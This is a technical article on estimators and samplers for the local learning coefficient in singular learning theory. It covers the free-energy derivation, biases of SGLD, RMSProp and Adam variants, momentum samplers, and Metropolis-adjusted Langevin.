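# Alternative samplers and estimators for local learning coefficients

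## What is being estimated, and why there are several ways to do it

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a model's loss is around one setting of its parameters, usually the one reached by training. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A low LLC means that a large region around the trained parameters does almost equally well, so researchers read the LLC as a measure of complexity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that image classifiers trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLCs and higher test accuracy.

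The same paper introduced the estimator that most people now use, which averages the loss over noisy gradient steps near the trained parameters. But the coefficient has several equivalent definitions, and each suggests a different way to estimate it.

### An exponent for low-loss volume

Take a model with d parameters w and n training examples. The loss L_n(w) is the average negative log-likelihood of those examples (for a classifier, the usual cross-entropy), and L(w) is the population loss, the same average over the distribution that produced the data. The anchor w0 is the trained parameter at which one wants the coefficient. Suppose for now that it is a local minimum of L, and write K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) for the excess loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in a small ball around w0 whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

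V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, the positive integer m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. So λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter when the tolerance is halved.

If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the low-loss set is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, and the curvatures affect only c. At a degenerate minimum, where the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has determinant zero, λ lies strictly between 0 and d/2 (Watanabe, 2024, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*). Watanabe also notes that the rank of the Hessian near a trained deep network is generally far smaller than the number of parameters, so d/2 is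 usually a large overestimate of λ for networks.

Two rules from the same review help build intuition. When K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, their coefficients add. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4, and a direction along which the loss does not change contributes nothing. When K is a product of such functions, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs, so K = w1²w2⁴ has λ = 1/4 at the origin. A tie for the smallest coefficient raises the multiplicity m. For K = u²v², with u and v between −1 and 1, the volume is exactly 2√ε(2 + log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

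Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, gives a change of variables that turns any analytic K, in local patches, into a product of even powers u_1^(2k_1)⋯u_d^(2k_d), with a volume element proportional to |u_1^(h_1)⋯u_d^(h_d)|. The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over the coordinates and patches near w0, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. λ is therefore always rational. The smallest LLC among the global minima is the global learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold.

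Finding the change of variables is hard, and exact values are known for only a few families of models, the largest being deep linear networks. For all other models, λ has to be estimated. A smooth, invertible change of parameters multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it changes c but not λ. This makes estimation easier, because a method can rescale the parameters without changing the quantity being estimated.

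### Tempering, localization and the Laplace transform

Most methods avoid counting volume in thousands or millions of dimensions and go by way of a probability distribution, the localized tempered posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w0‖²).

The inverse temperature β multiplies the total loss nL_n, so a smaller β gives a flatter distribution. The localization strength γ scales a quadratic penalty on distance from the anchor. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior under a flat prior.

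Some such pull is necessary, as the example K = w1²w2⁴ with an anchor at (0, 1) shows. Near the anchor, the loss rises quadratically in w1 and stays flat along w2, so the LLC is 1/2. The coefficient is only 1/4 on the line w2 = 0, one unit away, and an unrestrained sampler would eventually spend nearly all its time near that line if nβ were large. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives a candidate limit for this kind of noisy gradient motion, in which the process drifts from less to more degenerate parts of the minimum set under a force that can grow without bound as it approaches them. Whether the motion converges to this limit is open. Larsson also proves that a small enough ball around w0 contains no point more degenerate than w0 itself, so confining the sampler to such a ball is safe. A Gaussian pull does not confine it this way,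 however. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the coefficient it yields equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the proof to future work.

The link between this distribution and the volume is its normalizing constant Z(β), the integral of the right-hand side above over all w. Replace L_n by L for the moment and take out the anchor's loss:

Z(β) = exp(−nβL(w0)) ∫ exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w) dw,

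where φ is the Gaussian factor. Now group the parameters by their excess loss. Let v(t) be the derivative of V at t, that is, the amount of volume per unit of excess loss at level t, which physicists call the density of states. Weighting the volume by φ alters only the constant c, because φ is positive at the anchor. The integral becomes

∫ exp(−nβt) v(t) dt,

with t running from zero to infinity. This is the Laplace transform of v, as *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) points out. For small t the volume law gives v(t) ≈ cλ t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1), a form that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives from the resolution. Substitute s = nβt, and the integral for large nβ is approximately

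c Γ(λ+1) (nβ)^(−λ) (log nβ)^(m−1),

where Γ is the gamma function. The exponential suppresses every t much larger than 1/(nβ), which is why the behaviour of v near zero fixes the behaviour of Z at large nβ. Karamata's Tauberian theorem, which Larsson cites for this step, connects the two sets of asymptotics, so λ is recoverable from either V or Z.

### Four routes to the same number

Taking logarithms gives the free energy:

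−log Z(β) = nβL(w0) + λ log(nβ) − (m−1) log log(nβ) + constant.

A one-parameter example can be used to check each route. Let K(w) = w⁴ with a flat prior, and let nβ be large enough that the ends of the parameter range do not matter. The condition w⁴ ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4), λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The second derivative at zero vanishes, so a curvature-based method detects nothing here, and d/2 is wrong by a factor of two. The density of states is t^(−3/4)/2. Multiplying this by exp(−nβt) shows that the scaled excess loss nβK follows a Gamma(1/4, 1) distribution, whose density is proportional to t^(−3/4) exp(−t). More generally, when m = 1, nβK approaches a Gamma(λ, 1) distribution as nβ grows, whose mean and variance are both λ.

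The mean-loss estimator is nβ(average sampled loss − loss at the anchor). It comes from differentiating −log Z once with respect to nβ, which gives the average loss under the tempered posterior. Subtracting the anchor's loss and multiplying by nβ gives λ − (m−1)/log(nβ) plus smaller terms. For w⁴ the estimator gives 1/4, which matches Larsson's more general result that the stationary mean for w^(2k) is 1/(2k).

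Differentiating log Z twice gives the variance of the loss, and (nβ)² times that variance also tends to λ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) presents both formulas and traces the variance formula to work by Imai in 2019. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the variance, so this estimator doesn't require knowing the loss at the bottom of the basin. However, it needs more samples. For N independent draws of a Gamma(λ, 1) variable, the sample mean has variance λ/N, while the sample variance has variance of about (2λ² + 6λ)/N. Matching the precision of the mean therefore takes 6.5 times as many draws for w⁴ and 206 times as many for λ = 100.

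**The free energy.** One can also estimate log Z and measure how fast it falls as log(nβ) grows. In the w⁴ example, −log Z is (1/4)log(nβ) plus a constant, so the slope is exactly 1/4. log Z is not an average over samples at any one temperature, but it can be computed from such averages at many temperatures. The free energy, −log Z, at β = 1 minus its value at β = 0 equals the mean total loss integrated over β from 0 to 1. Thermodynamic integration estimates this integral by running chains at different values of β.

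The inverse Laplace transform leads back to the volume V(ε), which some methods measure without sampling a posterior. λ is the limit of log V(ε)/log ε as ε → 0, but at any tolerance one can reach, the constant c distorts this ratio. For w⁴, where λ = 1/4, V(10⁻⁴) = 0.2 and the ratio is 0.175. At ε = 10⁻⁸ it is still only 0.212. Comparing the volumes at these two tolerances cancels c. The volume falls tenfold while the tolerance falls ten-thousandfold, which gives λ = log 10/log 10⁴ = 1/4.

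All four are exact in the limit and agree exactly on w⁴, which is an unusually simple case. When the multiplicity is above one, the mean and the variance fall below λ by an amount that shrinks only as 1/log(nβ). Cai notes this effect for u²v², where the expected value at nβ = 10⁴ is still below λ = 1/2.

### Why β = 1/log n

The derivation so far used the population loss, but in practice only L_n is available. Its random error matters most where the excess loss is small. When the total excess loss is nK, the error is about √(nK). The tempered posterior concentrates where nK is about 1/β, so after multiplying by β, the signal is of order one and the error is of order √β. Lowering β therefore reduces the error, but nβ must be large for the volume law to apply. Both conditions are met if β goes to zero slowly as n grows.

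The particular choice 1/log n comes from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, who had a different aim. He wanted the free energy at β = 1, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models, from a single sampling run. The mean total loss decreases as β rises, and the free energy is its integral over β from 0 to 1 (with a normalized prior, the value at β = 0 is zero). By the mean value theorem there is then exactly one β between 0 and 1 at which the mean total loss equals the free energy. Watanabe proved that this β, multiplied by log n, converges to 1. He proved as well that for β = β0/log n, with β0 any positive constant,

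mean of nL_n(w) = nL_n(w0) + λ log n/β0 + U_n √(λ log n/(2β0)) + a bounded remainder,

where U_n is random with mean zero and, if the model can represent the true distribution, variance below 1. Here w0 is a minimum of the population loss.

With β0 = 1, subtracting nL_n(w0) and dividing by log n gives an estimate equal to λ plus a random error of up to about √(λ/(2 log n)), plus terms of order 1/log n. With a million examples, the random error can reach 0.095 when λ = 1/4, which is more than a third of λ, and about 1.9 when λ = 100, which is about two percent. The random error vanishes in a class of models that includes all regular ones, but it need not vanish where K behaves like w⁴.

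The argument for a temperature of 1/log n is about estimating the free energy, and it does not show that this temperature is best for estimating λ. Even for the free energy, 1/log n is only the large-n value, and *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) calls finding the exact temperature for a given dataset a challenging task. Current work on language models often treats β as a setting to choose, alongside n and γ, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does.

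The choice of anchor is a second difference between the theorem and practice. The trained parameter approximately minimizes L_n, not L, so its training loss is too low. Watanabe warns that in singular models the resulting gap in total loss stays bounded as n grows but can be much larger than d/2, in which case dividing it by log n hardly makes it small. However, Lau and colleagues saw no adverse effect when they anchored deep linear networks at minima found by training.

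### The baseline and its weaknesses

What remains is to sample. The standard choice is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011: gradient descent on random subsets of the data, with Gaussian noise added at each step. Starting from w0, the chain moves by

w_(t+1) = w_t − (η/2)[nβ∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w0)] + √η ξ_t,

where η is the step size, L_B is the loss on a fresh minibatch B, and ξ_t is standard normal noise. After discarding an initial stretch, one averages the loss over the remaining T steps:

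estimate = nβ[(1/T) Σ L_n(w_t) − L_n(w0)].

To save computation, implementations use the minibatch loss already computed for the gradient step instead of the full-dataset loss, so a sample takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) has 1/β in front of the difference in total loss, but the factor should be β. In the w⁴ example, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), which must be multiplied by nβ to give the correct coefficient of 1/4.

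SGLD uses minibatch gradients and has no accept-or-reject step to correct its errors, so its finite step size η biases the estimate. Consider one quadratic direction with full-data gradients and no localization, and let h be nβ times the curvature. The update is then linear, and the direction's long-run contribution to the estimate is (1/2)/(1 − ηh/4) instead of 1/2. This is 0.67 at ηh = 1 and diverges as ηh approaches 4. Shrinking η makes this bias negligible, but the same η applies to every direction, and a direction a thousand times flatter takes about a thousand times as many steps to explore. This problem motivates both preconditioners, matrices that rescale the steps parameter by parameter, and corrected samplers, which accept or reject each proposal using the full-data loss. Minibatch gradients add further noise and, as Furman and Lau acknowledge, remove the formal guarantee of unbiased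 sampling.

There is also no proof that the chain converges in the landscapes where the LLC is interesting. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark paper by Hitchcock and Hoogland, says existing convergence guarantees are unlikely to be compatible with degeneracy, and lists why local minibatch sampling works in practice as an open theoretical problem. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) observes that without known values to compare against, it is difficult even to measure whether a chain has converged, and tuning it can take a lot of work. An experiment in *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) shows how SGLD estimates can go wrong. After a search over a five-by-five grid of settings, SGLD gave 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network, and the chains agreed with one another. But with fixed settings on a network with a different activation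 function, it gave 157 ± 57, and the chains clearly disagreed. For a single dead unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient.

Working at one temperature is a limitation even with a perfect sampler. A single average isn't enough to tell whether nβ is large enough for the power law to hold, or to separate λ from the effect of the multiplicity. It also depends entirely on the anchor's loss. Cai calculates that when the anchor sits on a slope with gradient g and no curvature, the mean-loss estimator returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ and the variance estimator returns (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. Neither is a learning coefficient, but the second could be mistaken for one because it is positive.

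The alternatives to the baseline differ mainly in which part of it they replace.

| Method | Part it changes | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGLD with the mean-loss estimator | (baseline) | Averages the loss over minibatch steps at one β |
| Preconditioned and momentum samplers | Sampler | Rescale steps parameter by parameter, or carry velocity from one step to the next |
| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Sampler | Accept or reject proposals using the full-data loss |
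| Variance estimator | Estimator | Uses the spread of the loss, with no anchor loss |
| Several temperatures | Estimator | Fits the change in mean loss as β changes |
| Thermodynamic integration | Estimator | Integrates the mean loss over β to get the free energy |
| Volume along random directions | Estimator | Measures V(ε) without sampling a posterior |
| Nested sampling | Both | Samples below a falling loss threshold and tracks the remaining volume |

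## Minibatch samplers with adaptive step sizes or momentum

The smallest change to the baseline is to keep its minibatches and alter only how it steps. Keeping minibatches saves computation. For networks of 100,000 parameters and more, Furman and Lau ran SGLD for 50,000 steps, with batches of 500 from a million examples. The whole chain takes about as much computation as 25 gradients over the full dataset, and a full-data sampler would barely move from the anchor in 25 steps.

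### What a single step size costs

The reason to change the step is the error that a single step size η causes, which in a quadratic direction turns a contribution of 1/2 into (1/2)/(1 − ηh/4), with h equal to nβ times the curvature. The formula follows from the SGLD update. With w measured from the anchor, full-data gradients and no localization, it is

w_(t+1) = (1 − ηh/2) w_t + √η ξ_t.

In the long run, each step leaves the variance s of w unchanged, so s = (1 − ηh/2)² s + η. This gives s = 1/(h(1 − ηh/4)), whereas the correct variance is 1/h. The scaled excess loss is hw²/2, so its mean is also too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/4). The chain diverges at ηh = 4 because the multiplier 1 − ηh/2 reaches −1 there.

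If h is 1 in one direction and 10,000 in another, stability requires η below 0.0004, and even at that limit the flat direction's relaxation time is about 2/(ηh) = 5,000 steps. Keeping the steep direction's error to 5% requires a still smaller step, with ηh ≈ 0.19 in that direction, or η ≈ 0.000019. The flat direction's relaxation time is then about 105,000 steps. Because the chain starts at the anchor, where the excess loss is zero, a direction has reached only a fraction 1 − exp(−ηht) of its final contribution after t steps. At this smaller step size, the flat direction contributes 0.31 instead of 0.5 after 50,000 steps.

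Steep directions raise the estimate and flat ones lower it, and at some step size the two errors cancel. A correct estimate therefore doesn't prove that the chain sampled correctly. Furman and Lau report that, in practice, too small a step leads to underestimates and too large a step leads to overestimates or numerical overflow.

Minibatch noise makes the limit on η stricter. If the model is well specified, the variance of a single example's gradient in a direction equals the curvature in that direction. Batches of size m then multiply the direction's contribution by a further factor of 1 + (nβ/m)(ηh/4). With a million examples, β = 1/log n and batches of 500, nβ/m is about 145, so the error from minibatch noise is about 145 times the error from the finite step. Synthetic tests can miss this effect. Furman and Lau used noiseless labels for their deep linear networks, so every example's gradient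 vanishes at the true parameter and minibatches add almost no noise near it.

In practice, people retune the step size for each model. Furman and Lau lowered η from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for networks of a hundred million, and raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the step sizes its SGLD chains needed for numerical stability in five experiments, which range from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³.

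The four alternatives below follow the pseudocode printed in the benchmark paper *From Global to Local*. Each also takes the settings of plain SGLD (η, γ, nβ and the batch size).

| Sampler | State besides w | Extra settings | Change to the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSProp-SGLD | Running mean v of squared gradients | Decay b, stability constant a | A separate step size for each parameter |
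| AdamSGLD | v, and a running mean m of gradients | Decays b1 and b2, constant a | The same, with a smoothed gradient |
| SGHMC | Velocity p | Friction α | The gradient changes the velocity |
| SGNHT | Velocity p and friction α_t | Starting friction α_0 | The same, with friction that adjusts itself |

### RMSProp-SGLD

RMSProp is an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same quantity as a preconditioner for SGLD. In the benchmark's version, each parameter follows these rules, with g_t the minibatch gradient of the average loss:

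v_t = b v_(t−1) + (1 − b) g_t²

v̂_t = v_t/(1 − b^(t+1))

η_t = η/(√v̂_t + a)

w_(t+1) = w_t − (η_t/2)[nβ g_t + γ(w_t − w0)] + √η_t ξ_t

The first line averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − b) steps, or 100 steps at the usual b = 0.99. The second corrects for an average that starts at zero. However, the benchmark starts v at 1, so the first v̂ is about 99 and the first steps are about a tenth of η. The steps grow over the next thousand or so iterations as the starting value fades, creating an accidental warm-up. In the last line, η_t multiplies both the loss gradient and the pull towards the anchor, and sets the variance of the noise. The chain would therefore still target the localized tempered posterior if v were constant. Rescaling only the loss gradient would change the target.

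RMSProp only partly achieves the goal Li and colleagues describe, which is equal curvature in all directions. In a quadratic direction under the tempered posterior, the mean squared gradient is proportional to h, and in a well-specified model so is the variance of the minibatch noise. √v is then proportional to √h, and so is η_t h. In the earlier example, the ratio of η_t h between the two directions falls from 10,000 to 100. With the steep direction again held to a 5% error, the flat one relaxes in about 1,050 steps instead of 105,000.

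The constant a matters more for LLCs than for most uses of the method because it limits the step size in degenerate directions. Where the loss is exactly flat, v falls towards zero and the step size rises to η/a. Only the pull confines the chain in these directions, and the chain is stable only if ηγ/a is below 4. The pull also reduces the contribution of a quadratic direction from 1/2 to (1/2)h/(h + γ), so the estimate misses most of the contribution from any direction with h well below γ. Preconditioning doesn't correct this because the error is in the target distribution.

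Li and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 0.16 and 1. Over a wide range of step sizes, it recovered the covariance matrix more accurately than plain SGLD and produced less correlated samples, with the largest gains at large steps. The quadratic formula explains why, since at η = 0.3 plain SGLD inflates the smaller variance by 88% and RMSProp scaling cuts that to about 20%. On a logistic regression with 123 parameters, the two samplers reached the same test error, 14.85%, but the preconditioned one took fewer than 4,000 steps and plain SGLD at least twice as many. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the largest network had an error of 1.14% with the preconditioned sampler and 1.40% with SGLD. Prediction error is weak evidence about volume, though, because moving along flat directions barely changes the network's outputs, so a chain can miss most of them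 and still predict well.

### The missing drift correction

A preconditioner that depends on position needs an extra term. Write G(w) for the diagonal matrix of rescaling factors, here 1/(√v + a). Li and colleagues' full update is

w_(t+1) = w_t + (η/2)[G(w_t)∇log p(w_t) + Γ(w_t)] + √(η G(w_t)) ξ_t,

where p is the target density and Γ_i is the derivative of G_ii with respect to w_i. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) has the same term in continuous time, as the divergence of the preconditioner. The benchmark's pseudocode for RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD leaves it out.

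In one dimension, omitting Γ makes the long-run density proportional to p(w)/G(w) instead of p(w) when the step size is small. The chain spends more time where its steps are short, which is where gradients are large. Gradients tend to be larger where the loss is higher, so the average loss and the estimated LLC come out too high.

The error can be large at a degenerate point. For example, in the regression model y = w²x + noise with true w equal to zero, the excess loss is proportional to w⁴, so λ = 1/4. The noise in a single example's gradient is proportional to w, so √v is roughly proportional to |w| when minibatch noise dominates. The chain then samples from p(w)|w|. In the formula (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) for the learning coefficient, the factor |w| raises h_j from 0 to 1, which raises the estimate from 1/4 to 1/2, the value for an ordinary, nondegenerate direction. The full error occurs only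 if a is small compared with √v and the chain moves slowly enough for v to track its position.

Li and colleagues deliberately dropped the term to save computation. They prove that dropping it adds at most a constant times (1 − b)²/b³ to the mean squared error of an average, or about 0.0001 times that constant at b = 0.99. The argument is reasonable for a chain that moves fast relative to the memory of v, because the newest gradient has a weight of only 1 − b in v, so v hardly responds to the current position. But in a slow direction, the older gradients also come from near the current position, so v responds to that position almost fully. The theorem also requires a decreasing step size and bounded gradients, whereas LLC estimation uses a constant step size, and the gradients of a deep linear network with two or more layers are unbounded.

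Ordinary networks may suffer less than the w² example suggests. In the model y = uvx + noise, a two-layer linear network with one unit per layer, the noise in the gradient for u is proportional to v and doesn't depend on u. Since Γ involves only the derivative of each factor with respect to its own parameter, it is close to zero whenever label noise dominates. The same holds for any network whose output is linear in each weight separately. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative inputs with zero, are piecewise linear in each weight, so they are included. The result fails for networks that square their hidden activations, and for linear networks with noiseless labels, where the gradient for u is proportional to uv² if the true product is zero.

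RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimate the LLC at the less degenerate of the benchmark's two types of test point, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The missing Γ term may be the cause, since omitting it would bias the estimates upward. Restoring Γ would test this, as would freezing v after burn-in, because a constant preconditioner needs no correction.

### Rescaled ReLU networks

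A preconditioner also determines whether estimates respect the symmetries of a network. In a ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights W1 and biases b1 by a positive number s and multiplying the next layer's weights W2 by s leaves both the output and the true LLC unchanged. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) points out that flatness measures based on the Hessian generally lack this invariance, which is one reason to prefer the LLC as a measure of complexity.

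A finite sampler doesn't automatically preserve the invariance. Dividing W1 by s multiplies the curvature along it by s², and multiplying W2 by s divides its curvature by s². At s = 100, the ratio of the first layer's curvature to the second's grows by a factor of 10⁸. Plain SGLD would need steps 10,000 times smaller for the first layer and 10,000 times larger for the second.

Furman and Lau varied the rescaling factor s over eight orders of magnitude in small ReLU networks, and their estimates stayed the same up to statistical error. They used a preconditioner set by hand from the known value of s. They give its entries as s² for W1 and b1, 1/s² for W2, and 1 elsewhere. For the rescaling as they define it, s² and 1/s² should be swapped, because if W1 shrinks by a factor of s, its steps must also shrink by a factor of s, and their variance by s².

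With the correct matrix, the rescaled chain is the original chain in different units, step for step, except for the pull towards the anchor. The test therefore checks that the code follows the algebra and that the pull had little influence. The pull could have affected the result, because a pull of strength γ on the enlarged W2 acts on the original W2 with strength s²γ. The test doesn't show that a sampler could learn the right scaling by itself, and Furman and Lau acknowledge that in practice one has to learn the preconditioner adaptively.

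RMSProp would correct only part of the mismatch. Dividing W1 by s multiplies its gradient by s, so √v grows by a factor of s. The step variance then shrinks by a factor of s, but invariance requires it to shrink by s². At s = 100, the gap between the layers would be a factor of 10⁴ instead of 10⁸. Full invariance to this kind of rescaling would require dividing by v instead of √v, with a negligible stabilizing constant in the denominator.

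### AdamSGLD

AdamSGLD follows the optimizer Adam, which smooths the gradient as well as rescaling it. It keeps v as before, with decay b2, and adds a running mean of the gradients themselves:

m_t = b1 m_(t−1) + (1 − b1) g_t

The running mean, after a start-up correction like the one for v, replaces g_t in the RMSProp-SGLD update. (The printed corrections use exponent t instead of t + 1, so they would divide by zero at the first step.) The average doesn't include the pull towards the anchor, so the pull acts without delay.

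Smoothing is harmless in an optimizer that converges to a point, but it changes the distribution of a sampler. The average lags behind the chain, so the restoring force in a steep direction depends on where the chain was several steps earlier. For a quadratic direction with a constant step size η_i, solving for the long-run variance as before gives, for small steps,

contribution ≈ (1/2)[1 + η_i h/4 + η_i h b1/(2(1 − b1))].

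At b1 = 0.9, Adam's usual value, the last two terms add up to 4.75 η_i h, compared with 0.25 η_i h without smoothing, so the error is 19 times as large at the same step size. At η_i h = 0.05, AdamSGLD overestimates the contribution by 24%, and RMSProp-SGLD with the same η_i by 1.3%. Smoothing also has little benefit. The weights in the average sum to one, so each minibatch's error still enters the chain in full, spread over several steps, and in the slow directions this spreading makes almost no difference.

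### Momentum: SGHMC and SGNHT

Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) treats w as the position of a particle with a velocity p. The loss and the pull act on the velocity, friction slows it, and noise keeps it moving:

p_(t+1) = (1 − α)p_t − (η/2)[nβ g_t + γ(w_t − w0)] + √(2αη) ξ_t

w_(t+1) = w_t + p_t

Despite the name, it has no accept-or-reject step, unlike full-data Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

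Momentum helps because a particle with a steady velocity travels a distance proportional to the number of steps, whereas a random walk travels a distance proportional to its square root. If the curvatures again have a ratio of 10,000, with ηh = 2 in the steep direction, plain SGLD needs about 10,000 steps to relax the flat direction, while a well-implemented momentum sampler with friction α = 0.02 needs about 100. This speedup doesn't require a preconditioner, but the user has to choose the friction, and the best value depends on the flattest direction that matters.

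Low friction also amplifies minibatch noise. Each noisy gradient gives the velocity a random push that lasts about 1/α steps. At the same η, the noise adds 1/α times as much variance to w as it does in SGLD, or 50 times as much at α = 0.02. This forces a smaller step, which can cancel much of the gain in speed.

The printed SGHMC pseudocode in *From Global to Local* adds noise with twice the correct variance. With noise variance 2αη, the velocity variance settles at about η, but a force with the factor η/2 requires a velocity variance of η/2, so the noise variance should be αη. As printed, the chain samples at half the intended inverse temperature, and with a weak pull the mean-loss estimate tends to 2λ. The paper nevertheless reports accurate SGHMC estimates at the best step size, so either the code differs from the pseudocode or slow exploration cancels the excess.

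The second detail is the order of the updates. The scheme moves the position by the old velocity p_t, which is stable on a quadratic direction only while ηh is below 2α. Moving by the new velocity p_(t+1) raises the limit to 8 − 4α. At α = 0.02, the two limits are 0.04 and 7.92. With the lower limit, the flat direction in the example again needs about 10,000 steps, so momentum doesn't help.

The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) addresses the problem of unknown minibatch noise. It uses the same two updates but lets the friction vary. When the particle moves too fast on average, because the minibatches have added energy, the friction rises, and when it moves too slowly, the friction falls. A rule that does this is

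α_(t+1) = α_t + ‖p_t‖²/d − η/2,

where d is the number of parameters and η/2 is the correct mean squared velocity. If the injected noise has a fixed variance α_0 η and the minibatches add B to the variance of each velocity update, the friction settles near α_0 + B/η, which offsets the extra noise without anyone having to measure B.

The printed rule omits the square on ‖p_t‖, which would make the target speed depend on the number of parameters, and uses η in place of η/2. It also scales the injected noise with the current friction α_t, so increasing the friction adds noise and can never fully offset the noise from the minibatches. Even under the correct rule, a single friction can only balance the noise on average, so parameters with noisier gradients than the rest remain too hot. The adjustment is also slow, taking about 2α/η steps. At α = 0.1 and η = 10⁻⁷, a typical step size for plain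 SGLD in Furman and Lau's experiments, that is two million steps, 40 times the length of the benchmark's chains.

In the benchmark, the momentum samplers do best on small networks and the preconditioned ones do best on large networks. Since preconditioning and momentum address different problems, Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest combining them.

### Use in 2026

Current work mostly uses preconditioned SGLD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) uses it to estimate LLCs in reinforcement learning. The tempered posterior has the same form as before, with an estimate of the agent's regret (how far its expected return falls short of the best possible) in place of the training loss. In a gridworld where the agent must reach a piece of cheese, the estimated LLC jumps up during training when the regret drops. A result like this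 depends on changes in the LLC between checkpoints, so it would still hold if an error inflated every estimate by a similar factor, but it might not hold if the error depended on how degenerate the checkpoint is, as the error from the missing drift correction does.

The largest example uses the sampler for something other than estimating the LLC. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran RMSProp-SGLD on a reward model (a network that scores chatbot answers) built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used the samples to estimate how each training example affects the model's losses on a benchmark, then reweighted the training data accordingly. The retrained model was 14.2 percentage points more accurate on the benchmark pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. So samples from a nine-billion-parameter network can carry useful information about the loss around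 the anchor, but this result doesn't test whether they have the right volume scaling.

Such a run is far from the textbook case. Wang and colleagues used η = 10⁻⁷, nβ = 300, γ = 50,000, b = 0.99, a = 0.1 and batches of 16, with four chains of 100 draws and 30 steps between draws. Their a is 10,000 times Li and colleagues' default of 10⁻⁵. In a flat direction, that default would make ηγ/a equal to 500, far above the stability limit of 4, whereas a = 0.1 makes it 0.05.

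The large constant also turns off most of the preconditioning. If the chain moves all nine billion parameters, a typical gradient entry reaches 0.1 only when the full gradient's norm is around 9,500. Below that, √v is small compared with a for most parameters, and the sampler is close to plain SGLD with a step size of 10⁻⁶. The pull also outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below γ/(nβ), which is about 167. In an LLC estimate with these settings, a quadratic direction of curvature 1 would contribute 0.003 instead of 0.5.

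## Metropolis-adjusted Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A corrected sampler removes the step-size error of the minibatch samplers by using the full dataset to accept or reject each proposed step. With the right acceptance rule, the chain's long-run distribution is exactly the localized tempered posterior at any step size, so a badly chosen step size slows sampling but doesn't bias that distribution. Corrected samplers are therefore the natural reference for models small enough to process the whole dataset at every step.

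The case for these samplers is strongest at degenerate minima. *From Global to Local* collects results showing that uncorrected Langevin sampling diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. It also proves that the loss of an N-layer deep linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows that fast with two or more layers. For example, with the loss w⁴, nβ = 10⁴, η = 0.01 and no noise, a chain at 0.2 jumps to −1.4 and then to 547. An acceptance test would almost certainly reject the first jump, which raises nβK from 16 to about 38,000.

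The same example suggests why SGLD usually works without an acceptance test. At η = 0.001 the instability starts at |w| = 0.32, where the density is e^(−100) times its peak, and no practical chain gets that far.

### The Langevin proposal and its correction

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) proposes an SGLD step computed with the full-data gradient. Write U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w0‖², so that the target density is proportional to exp(−U). From the current point w, the algorithm does the following:

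1. Propose w' = w − (η/2)∇U(w) + √η ξ, with ξ standard normal.
2. Compute r = exp(U(w) − U(w')) · q(w|w')/q(w'|w), where q(w'|w) ∝ exp(−‖w' − w + (η/2)∇U(w)‖²/(2η)) is the density of proposing w' from w.
3. Move to w' with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at w and count it again as a sample.

The factor q is needed because the gradient makes some moves more likely to be proposed than their reversals. Including it makes the long-run flow from w to w' equal the flow back. This condition, called detailed balance, keeps the target distribution unchanged from step to step.

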